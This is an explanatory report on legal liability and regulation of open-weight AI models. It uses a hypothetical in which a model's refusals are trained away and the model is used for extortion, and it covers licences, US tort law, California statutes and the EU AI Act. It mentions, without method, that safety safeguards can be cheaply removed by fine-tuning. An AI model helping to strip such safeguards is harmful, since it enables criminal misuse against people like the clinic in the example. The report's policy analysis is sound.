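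Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse on Hugging Face comes from how people derive models and is not an inevitable result of openness. The comparison with PyPI supports this only loosely, because the PyPI score measures how strict a licence is, while the audit measures whether anyone can tell which terms apply. They also excluded packages with no identifiable licence, which they say are rare, although missing licences cause much of the decline on Hugging Face.

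The team then simulated two kinds of platform rule for models with missing licences. Under an inheritance rule, the platform applies the terms of the model's ancestors. Under a mandatory declaration rule, every model the platform acts on must have a definite status, and the platform treats a model as restricted if no ancestor's licence can determine that status. The table gives the average horizon, in steps, for different levels of enforcement.

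| Share of missing licences the platform acts on | Inheriting the strictest ancestor's terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance performs poorly because many models have no ancestor with an identifiable licence. Mandatory declaration avoids that problem, but the average of 19.8 overstates how well it performs. The paper's point estimate at that level is only nine, and the simulated runs ranged from eight to more than 30. A default label also gives a model a clear status, but not necessarily a correct one. If the platform marks an unlabelled model as restricted, nobody has shown that the original developer imposed any restriction or that the user accepted one.

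### Takedowns by hosting platforms

A hosting platform can remove a model without waiting for a court to decide whether the licence is enforceable. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright notices to get unofficial copies of its Llama model removed from GitHub and elsewhere. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

Meta's complaint was about copying and would have applied equally to someone who wanted Llama for medical research, so it is weak evidence about whether a developer can enforce a ban on misuse. A dispute over a missing "Built with Llama" label would be equally weak evidence, because the label is a branding rule. A copyright complaint also depends on the developer owning a copyright, and a person who contests it can raise all the doubts about whether weights can be copyrighted.

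A platform is in a stronger legal position when it enforces its own rules, because uploaders accept those rules when they open an account. The platform therefore has a direct contract with them and needs no rights in the model. It can require uploaders to fill in a licence field and remove pages that leave it blank, which is roughly what mandatory declaration would involve. Xu and colleagues also suggest registries in which platforms would record each model's ancestry and inherited restrictions without relying on what uploaders disclose, though they consider such tools immature.

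### California's AI Transparency Act

Legislators can also require developers to put particular terms in their licences. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) did this to help people recognise AI-made images, video and audio. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users had to embed a hidden mark of origin in such content, and to require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the mark. A provider that learned a licensee had removed this ability had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

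After a delay, the first requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September California replaced the 96-hour revocation rule by enacting an amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Under the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), once a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send it a notice. A licensee that receives a notice must fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and must report back within 96 hours. If no report arrives, or the report shows that the licensee has done neither, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. Providers have no duty to monitor licensees.

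Developers of open models had objected to an earlier draft that required termination. The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post on that draft, explains that a developer cannot withdraw permission it has granted under the MIT or Apache licence. The option to send a notice seems to solve this, because the statute now directly requires a licensee to stop once it receives the notice, even if the licence cannot end. Henderson and Lemley had recommended something similar in principle, arguing that statutes should separate good uses of AI from bad ones so that the public need not rely on companies' private terms.

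SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that Californians can publicly access. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer weights for download may not knowingly offer systems that fail to place the required marks. The Build warns that cautious platforms may respond with crude filters or by blocking Californians. It also points out that a user who has the weights can remove the marking step in an afternoon, which makes it hard to know what a duty to place marks "to the extent it is technically feasible" means for an open-weight model.

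### What Calder's licence could achieve

The California Act would not have helped the clinic in Ohio, because the Act's marking rules do not apply to text or software code. Calder would have to rely on its own licence, which applies to fewer people with each step away from the original download.

The firm in Lyon clicked to accept the terms and passed them on, so Calder has a contract with a company it can identify. If the firm had sold Calder-Ops to a known criminal, Calder could have sued with some hope of success. The anonymous modifier broke the licence by removing it, and may have agreed to it beforehand, depending on how the platform displayed it, but Calder would have to find this person before it could sue.

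The chat site downloaded a copy with no licence attached and never agreed to any terms, so Calder could only bring a claim against it under copyright. If Calder did own a copyright in the weights, the site could be liable, because the modifier had no right to distribute copies without the terms. Even then, Calder would have no copyright or contract claim against the extortionist, who sent requests to a website without copying any weights or accepting Calder's licence. The police have better grounds than Calder to pursue the extortionist.

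The licence is still useful before any harm occurs. The firm in Lyon and its customers can see from it what Calder forbids, and the platform can delete the renamed copy simply because the licence is missing, without proof of an attack. The licence also gives Calder bargaining power. If it required large hosts to sign a separate agreement, as Kimi K3's does, Calder could insist on monitoring in that agreement. Preemption is less of a threat to a negotiated contract that includes a promise to pay.

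## When a developer is liable for someone else's misuse

The clinic in Ohio never accepted Calder's licence, but it can sue Calder without a contract. Tort law lets people claim compensation from someone who wrongfully harmed them, even a stranger. State judges make most tort law in the United States, so a claim that succeeds in one state may fail in another.

The clinic's main claim would be negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. It would have to show that Calder owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the attack, and that the law covers the kind of loss it suffered. To prove causation, the clinic would have to show that the attack would not have happened without the breach (factual cause) and that the connection between them is close enough to make it fair to hold Calder responsible (proximate cause).

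Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, consider a company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how criminals could use it, and somebody then uses it to make a destructive computer worm. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law, but they expect states to disagree with one another, as states have over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

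### Duty and damage

People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone they foreseeably endanger. A contract can sometimes limit this duty, but only between the people who agreed to it. The MIT licence, for example, disclaims all of the author's liability. That may defeat a claim by someone who downloaded the model, but it doesn't affect a claim by a clinic that was harmed by the model's misuse and never agreed to the licence.

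Judges can still decide that a whole category of defendants owes no duty. Car dealers don't have to check that their customers can legally drive. In 2023 California's highest court held that employers owe no duty to stop workers from carrying Covid home to their families, because such a duty would burden the community. Calder would ask for a similar exception for publishers of general-purpose models. The clinic would cite *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court held that those who keep anthrax owe a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

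Neither precedent fits well, since Calder gave its model away deliberately and the model has many good uses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse, which he attributes to some people in the industry. He doesn't try to say exactly how far the duty should extend.

Liability also depends on the kind of damage. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The fees the clinic lost over nine days might not qualify, and courts could disagree about whether locking files damages property. A patient whose condition worsened because the clinic turned them away would have a more clearly covered injury, but would have to prove one more step in the chain of causation.

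### What reasonable care would have required

Judges often explain breach as a comparison of costs and benefits, following Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. That expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by how much the precaution would reduce its probability.

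The following numbers are invented. Suppose Calder could have let hospitals and software companies use the model for three months before it published the weights, so that they could repair weaknesses first. The delay would have cost $20 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion loss in the following year from 0.5% to 0.2%. The expected saving is

(0.005 − 0.002) × $10 billion = $30 million.

This is more than $20 million, so omitting the delay looks negligent. Now suppose that an equally capable model was already available for download. Criminals could use that one instead, so the delay would cut the chance of the loss by only 0.02 percentage points:

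0.0002 × $10 billion = $2 million.

Omitting the delay now looks reasonable. The result changes at 0.2 percentage points, where the expected saving equals the cost.

Whether Calder was negligent also depends on whose costs the court counts. If the delay would have kept system administrators from making repairs worth $15 million, including that loss brings its full cost to $35 million, and Calder could have reasonably skipped it even in the first case. Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard largely because it can count such public benefits. He expects that, as powerful models become common, publishing one that is good at hacking could sometimes help defenders more than attackers.

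Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody could give them reliable probabilities for a new kind of attack. Under a standard California instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. They would probably focus on the fact that Calder tested only the version it planned to publish, although anyone could train away the model's refusals.

Calder might reply that other developers did no better. Courts give industry practice considerable weight, but it isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios, even though few owners supplied them, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

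### Whether the release caused the attack

The clinic would first have to prove that the extortionist used a descendant of Calder-1. This could be impossible, because the chat site kept no logs. Ramakrishnan points out that the need for proof gives developers a bad incentive to publish a model's weights instead of hosting it, because a hosted service's logs can help a victim build a case against the developer. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that choosing the riskier kind of release was itself careless.

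The clinic would also have to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the attack. If a comparable model was already available, the extortionist could probably have used that instead. A comparable model therefore weakens the clinic's case in two ways, because it makes the precaution less valuable and makes it likely that the attack would have happened anyway.

Courts sometimes relax the burden of proof when it would defeat too many deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed an excessive dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to show similar leniency to victims of attacks made with AI when there is strong evidence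 of carelessness. That could help the clinic argue that better testing would have changed Calder's decision, but it would help less if nobody could identify the model the extortionist used.

A claim against the firm in Lyon has a different weakness. The firm carelessly weakened the model's refusals, but this may have made no difference to the clinic, because the anonymous user then trained away the remaining refusals and could probably have removed the full set almost as easily.

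### The crimes in between

Even if the release was a factual cause, Calder would argue that the extortionist's crime broke the chain of responsibility. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to accept this defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many judges, has also long held that if the risk of a crime is what makes someone's conduct negligent, the crime doesn't relieve them of liability.

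Calder's licence forbids attacks on computer systems and its testers checked whether the model would help with them, so the company can hardly say that it never imagined such an attack. Acceptable-use terms that do little to stop an extortionist could help a victim prove that the developer saw the danger.

However, foreseeability is flexible, and judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable would seem unfair. Here, one stranger removed the safeguards, another rented out the model without keeping records, and a third committed extortion. A judge could easily decide that Calder's responsibility had ended by then. Some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable crimes. Congress also gave the gun industry broad protection by statute in 2005, but AI developers have no equivalent statute.

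*Responsibility follows control* notes that many states can hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. But a bartender can see the customer and refuse another drink. The chat site was in roughly the same position, since it could have watched for abuse and cut the extortionist off, whereas Calder never dealt with the extortionist.

Under a 2025 California law, defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. That would matter little in this case, because Calder would be blaming people rather than the AI system. If the clinic won, some states would make Calder pay only its own share of the fault, and the clinic would have to recover the rest from people it may never find.

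### Whether weights are a defective product

Product liability is a separate set of rules for companies that sell defective products, and under some versions a victim can win without proving carelessness. To use it, the clinic would have to show that the weights are a product, that they were defective, and that Calder sold or commercially distributed them.

American courts disagree about whether software is a product under liability law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on a published guide to pick mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* quotes the court's concern that liability could inhibit people from sharing "thoughts and theories". The court also suggested that software that fails to do its job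 might be treated differently from a book. Since then, a Missouri appeals court has treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product. In 2023 a California state court declined to treat social media platforms as products, while a federal court in the same state allowed product liability claims over some of their design features.

A file of weights is like a book in that it can contain dangerous knowledge, and like an app in that it does nothing until someone runs it. The European Union avoids the debate over which it resembles more because its new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

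The clinic would then need to identify a defect, and because its complaint concerns the whole model line, that would be a design defect. In some states, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Other states weigh the design's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer alternative was feasible. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that an influential 1998 restatement of the law adopted the second approach, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Under a standard California jury instruction, if a victim proves that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

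A safer Calder-1 is hard to describe, since retraining can remove refusals and defenders need much of what attackers know. The clinic's real complaint is that Calder published a working but dangerous model without adequate testing. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles such complaints better because it focuses on the developer's conduct, while design-defect rules focus on the finished product, whose weights were found by an automatic search and not designed in detail by anyone.

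Another difficulty is that many states excuse a manufacturer if someone substantially altered the product after it left the factory, although some do so only if the change was unforeseeable. Two people had altered Calder-1 before the chat site offered it.

### Whether a free download counts as a sale

Product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. A company that gives away one product to promote another can count as a commercial distributor. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks the rules arguably cover a developer that publishes weights for commercial advantage, such as increasing demand for its paid services, but almost certainly don't cover a developer with no such motive.

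By this reasoning, a company that uses free weights to attract customers to its hosted version would be easier to sue than a university that publishes a model for research. Kimi K3's licence looks like good evidence of a commercial purpose, because it requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Courts could extend product liability to all free releases, but the rules generally apply to everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who put a defective free model into a free app could then become liable along with the developer. Negligence law does not require a sale, so Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability could supplement negligence law but not replace it.

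### Whether openness deserves an exemption

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the usual reasons for requiring care still apply to developers who give their models to the public, although he accepts that donated models can be altruistic and very useful. Some people have assumed that open-source developers cannot be liable because they give their work away. Choi traces this idea to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected hospitals and other charities from lawsuits by people they had carelessly injured. Most American states abandoned or restricted the doctrine during the twentieth century.

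In an earlier article, Choi compared donated software with donations of tainted food and blood. Judges traditionally ignored whether a harmful item was donated, but legislatures later gave donors limited protection. For example, a 1996 federal law protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or deliberately cause harm. A similar rule for model weights could excuse Calder for an ordinary mistake in testing, but not for releasing the weights after its own tests showed a serious danger.

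Choi's argument seems right about immunity. Many of the largest open-weight developers are companies that stand to gain from free distribution, so they have a weaker claim to special treatment than charity hospitals had. Courts also already count public benefits when they weigh the burden of a precaution in a negligence case, so full immunity would count those benefits twice.

Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would allow one narrow exemption. Atkinson is a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and he is mostly concerned with copyright, privacy and breach of contract. To qualify for his safe harbour, an institution would have to meet four conditions:

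- It is a nonprofit organisation.
- Its main purpose is scientific research rather than product development.
- It releases its work only for non-commercial use, under licences that require people to share adaptations on the same terms.
- It gives access only to verified researchers.

The last condition rules out any model that the public can download, so Atkinson's proposal would protect controlled sharing among scientists but no open-weight release. Other developers could ask a democratic body for an exemption. Atkinson concedes that his approach could make open development prohibitively expensive, but he replies that supporters of open development haven't shown that the benefits justify the harm.

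AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that liability for misuse puts open developers at an unfair disadvantage. A company that hosts its model can cite its monitoring as evidence that it took care, but a company that publishes weights cannot, and courts and legislatures have given it little consistent guidance about what reasonable care means. This disadvantage is real, but open developers also benefit because attacks are hard to trace to downloaded weights, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

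*Responsibility follows control* offers a more moderate objection. It argues that Drupal, its author's project, isn't responsible every time someone builds a fraudulent website with its software, but is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. This is close to how negligence already works, since Calder's liability would depend on what it could have done before it lost control. The main disagreement is about how much of the later harm Calder should pay for if its release was careless.

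### Strict liability and losses too large to pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, favours strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain harms even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. He argues that the negligence standard mainly concerns how carefully someone carries out an activity, rather than whether they should do it at all. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent.

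Ramakrishnan also thinks general strict liability would cover too much. A model that teaches programming well might help a student become a successful hacker, and one that speeds up email might help malware distributors as well as businesses. Making developers pay for all such misuse would discourage them from offering useful abilities. Weil would use subsidies to make up for the lost public benefits, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could target them at the right abilities.

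Very large losses create a problem for both systems, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table below follow from his hypothetical numbers.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
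|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic programme, because its cost plus the developer's expected loss is $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay only the $50 million cost of that programme, making it the better choice.

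Ramakrishnan sees this as an advantage of negligence, but the advantage is limited. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would be better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy, even though moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one would cost only $150 million and spare the public $800 million in expected harm. Concern for its reputation might make a real company more careful than this, but the threat of damages alone would not.

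### Slow courts and reasons not to look

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first, which leaves developers with few rulings to learn from. By the time a court decided the case against Calder, developers might have released several more generations of models. Some victims will never sue because they don't know that a criminal used AI.

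Liability can also discourage safety research. A developer that tests its model for dangerous abilities can use the results to show it was careful, but it also creates evidence that it knew the risk, which could lead a jury to award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this problem especially serious for AI because the public depends heavily on developers to discover the dangers. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that fail to investigate harms or hire independent evaluators.

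He still doubts such changes would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and said detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous abilities were emerging and that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American victim may struggle to collect damages from a company that keeps its assets in China. The threat of a lawsuit probably influences American developers more, but their open-weight models are weaker.

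### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a special duty for developers of the largest models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and to consider how others might modify the model.

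The central obligation, quoted in Choi's *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders* (2024), was a "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from biological weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

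The mention of derivatives was particularly important for open-weight models. If Calder-1 had been large enough, Calder would have had to consider the risk from versions like Calder-Ops and the anonymous user's copy as well as from the original. A company that spent more than $10 million on extensive fine-tuning would itself have become responsible for the resulting model, but few of those who modify models spend close to that much.

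The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Early wording appeared to include copies on other people's computers, which no developer of an open-weight model could switch off. Wiener amended the requirement to cover only copies under the developer's control. The shutdown rule then allowed open release, but the duty of care still applied to derivatives that the developer could not recall.

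Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several prominent researchers opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on models that might disappear. Andrew Ng argued that liability should attach to particular applications rather than the general-purpose models beneath them. That principle would have excused Calder however careless its release had been, so his objection went beyond the shutdown rule.

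In August 2024 legislators softened the bill further. They replaced a requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, dropped a planned new agency, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

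The clinic's case partly supports Newsom's first point. A fairly small model could be enough to break into a clinic, and the damage would be far below $500 million. California's next major law on advanced AI, SB 53, relied on disclosure instead. But the veto didn't remove the ordinary duty of care, and Choi argues that courts can hear negligence claims against developers without a new statute.

### What the courts have decided

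The Free Speech Center cites a tracker of nearly 100 American liability cases against AI developers. The best known concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their own users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case and accepted that the chatbot could be a product. Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others, so no jury decided whether they had been negligent.

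Many similar suits against OpenAI followed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a boy who killed himself alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Another suit is closer to the clinic's case because the victim was not the user. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. But the alleged fault is still in how the chatbot responded to a disturbed person, whereas Calder-1's descendant competently did what a criminal asked.

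The suits that Ramakrishnan collects concern hosted services such as Character.AI, ChatGPT and Grok. No American court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable for a crime that someone else committed with downloaded weights. *Garcia* offers limited guidance, because Character Technologies ran the service and could have changed or suspended it at any time.

Public authorities have instead pursued people who misused open models. In 2024 federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man with using Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make obscene images of children. That August, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular websites that turned ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. The city said people had adapted open-source image models for this purpose, but it did not sue their developers. One operator settled in 2025 for $100,000, and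 the city reported ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California.

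## Exemptions for open models in European law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for developers in advance, whereas American courts settle most questions about a developer's responsibility after someone has been harmed. The Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes nearly all large language models. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name, even for free. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act exempts providers of some open models from some of them.

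### Why exempt open models at all

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for exempting open models, both from the Act's preamble. Freely shared models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information about usage has already been fairly transparent. Cost is another consideration, since a university that gives a model away has no income from it to pay for compliance.

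Transparency is a weak argument for the exemption where misuse is concerned. Weights don't reveal the results of the developer's own tests. The technical file that the Act requires for regulators must include those results, so an exempt developer has no duty to keep one of the most useful records. Legislators accepted a similar objection about training data. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so the duties on those two subjects remain.

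| Duty | Exempt open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
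| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | Yes |

The duties in the last row apply only to models with systemic risk, so they do not cover ordinary closed models either. The exemptions are in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a July 2026 reform left both unchanged.

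The documentation for companies that build on a model normally includes its acceptable-use policy, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An exempt developer doesn't have to supply this documentation, but it must publish some information about the model's capabilities and limitations.

### Models with systemic risk

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold, or of learning that it will.

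For a language model, a standard estimate of training operations is

6 × (weights used in each step) × (tokens of training text),

where a token is a short piece of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights in each step, so it would pass 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported training the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3.1 Pro is very probably over the line. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives 3.3 × 10^24, only a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 was about four months behind the best closed models when it came out. The threshold can therefore miss strong models that were cheap to train, but the Commission can designate such a model itself.

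A provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk rather than as proof that there is none. This is sensible for open-weight models, since anyone can remove their safeguards. Trailing the best closed models by a few months might support the provider's argument, but the Commission would also consider training compute and test scores.

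The Act does not ban publishing weights above the threshold, but it requires the provider to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 offers one way to show compliance. The Code's safety chapter requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider releases the model. Its suggested measures include holding back the weights at first. The Code also requires signatories to protect weights from theft until they publish them. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the Commission's list of signatories that August included no Chinese developer. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how they do so.

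### Use restrictions and revenue caps

Below the systemic-risk threshold, the exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It is less clear whether a licence can forbid harmful uses, because the European Commission gives two answers in its guidelines. In one paragraph it accepts no restrictions on use except requirements to credit the author or to share on comparable terms. In another it allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

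The passage about safety terms is more specific, so it probably takes precedence. On that reading, a short clause against serious harm is acceptable, but a long list of uses that the developer merely dislikes is not. Calder's ban on attacking computer systems should be allowed, especially if it applies only to attacks without the owner's permission. The Open Source Initiative would reject even that clause, so a model can be open source under the Act without meeting the usual definition.

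A revenue cap in the licence almost certainly disqualifies a model from the exemption, although the Commission never explicitly mentions such caps. The Commission rejects licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. It also counts charging for commercial use, or for "use over a certain scale", as monetisation, and revenue is a measure of scale.

Two real licences show the difference:

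- **Kimi K3.** The clause that makes large hosts sign a separate agreement is a commercial restriction triggered by size, so the licence fails. The rule that users must obey the law would have been harmless, and the rule about displaying the model's name may pass as a form of credit.
- **BLOOM.** The licence charges nothing and has no size limit, so only its list of forbidden uses could cost it the exemption. A ban on exploiting children is easy to defend as proportionate. The licence also forbids medical advice and the interpretation of medical results. A ban that broad is hard to call proportionate, so the licence probably fails as well, though less clearly than Moonshot's.

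It is also uncertain whether companies that publish weights to attract paying customers qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines allow optional paid services as long as the model itself stays free and fully usable, but the preamble, in a passage reproduced by DATUREX, denies the exemption to components monetised through "technical support or other services". A court could read this passage more strictly than the Commission does, and the guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

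The Act gives developers a small incentive to drop use restrictions, because the MIT and Apache licences clearly qualify for its open-model exemption and a responsible AI licence may not. The incentive is small because failing to qualify mostly means more paperwork. Developers of the largest models have no such incentive, since a model with systemic risk loses the exemption whatever its licence allows. Kimi K3 has as many weights in total as K3.1 Pro, so its licence probably makes no difference to its developer's duties.

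### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

Suppose Calder-1 has 50 billion weights and Calder trained it on 20 trillion tokens. That took

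6 × (50 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 operations,

so the threshold for a modifier is 2 × 10^24. The firm in Lyon fine-tuned the model on 200 million tokens of maintenance records, which took

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^6) = 6 × 10^19 operations.

The firm used about 33,000 times too little computing to become a provider under this test, which would have required training on nearly seven trillion tokens. The anonymous user probably used even less to train away the remaining refusals.

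If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. This works oddly for Calder-1, which is large but below the systemic-risk threshold, because a modifier who couldn't work out its training compute would become a provider at a level 60 times lower than a modifier who could.

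A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks.

The one-third compute test is easy to apply and exempts ordinary fine-tuning, which seems to be its purpose. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it. But the test measures the size of a change rather than its danger, and removing safeguards, the change that matters most for misuse, takes very little compute. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing a powerful model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk. It has given modifiers little reason to expect this, since it says in its FAQ that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third mark.

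### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers whether the law should do more about modifiers. Its main argument for regulating them directly is that a modifier can undo what the law required of the original developer, by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. The original developer cannot predict every change, and if the law regulates only that developer, the authorities may be unable to step in when its precautions fail.

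The main argument against regulating modifiers is that there are many of them, and more all the time. They range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world. Rules strict enough for the dangerous few could burden thousands of harmless projects, especially the smallest. Many modifiers also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes affect its risks.

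Governments could instead require the original developer to guard against dangerous modifications, or they could clarify how tort law applies to modifiers and publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and with duties on the original developer, then adding narrow duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

That order works better for closed models than for open ones. A developer that publishes weights can fulfill a duty to guard against modification only through what it does before release, including deciding whether to release the weights at all.

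A light duty on modifiers could still have helped in the Calder case. If the law had required the firm in Lyon to repeat Calder's refusal tests before publishing Calder-Ops, the firm would probably have noticed the damage. The tests would have cost little compared with developing the product. The duty would not have stopped the anonymous user, who was already ignoring the licence.

### A ban that covers open systems

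Besides its exemptions for models, the Act has a broader exemption for AI systems released as open source. An AI system is a model together with what people need to use it, such as an interface. This exemption does not cover high-risk systems, systems that must meet the Act's transparency rules, or practices that the Act prohibits.

The July 2026 reform added a prohibition that matters for open image generators. It bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

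The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adjusts these measures for open releases. Safeguards must address foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". A provider must therefore anticipate clever prompts, but probably not retraining of the model. If people do get around the safeguards, the corrective steps the provider must take depend partly on how it released the system, for example, as open source. Anyone who uses a system in the course of business to make the banned material also breaks the law, regardless of the system's safeguards.

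This seems a fair division of responsibility, but it leaves a gap. The ban applies to systems, and a file of weights with no interface is usually just a model. Someone who publishes only weights tuned to make such images could argue that the ban doesn't apply to them, although the operator of a nudification website could not.

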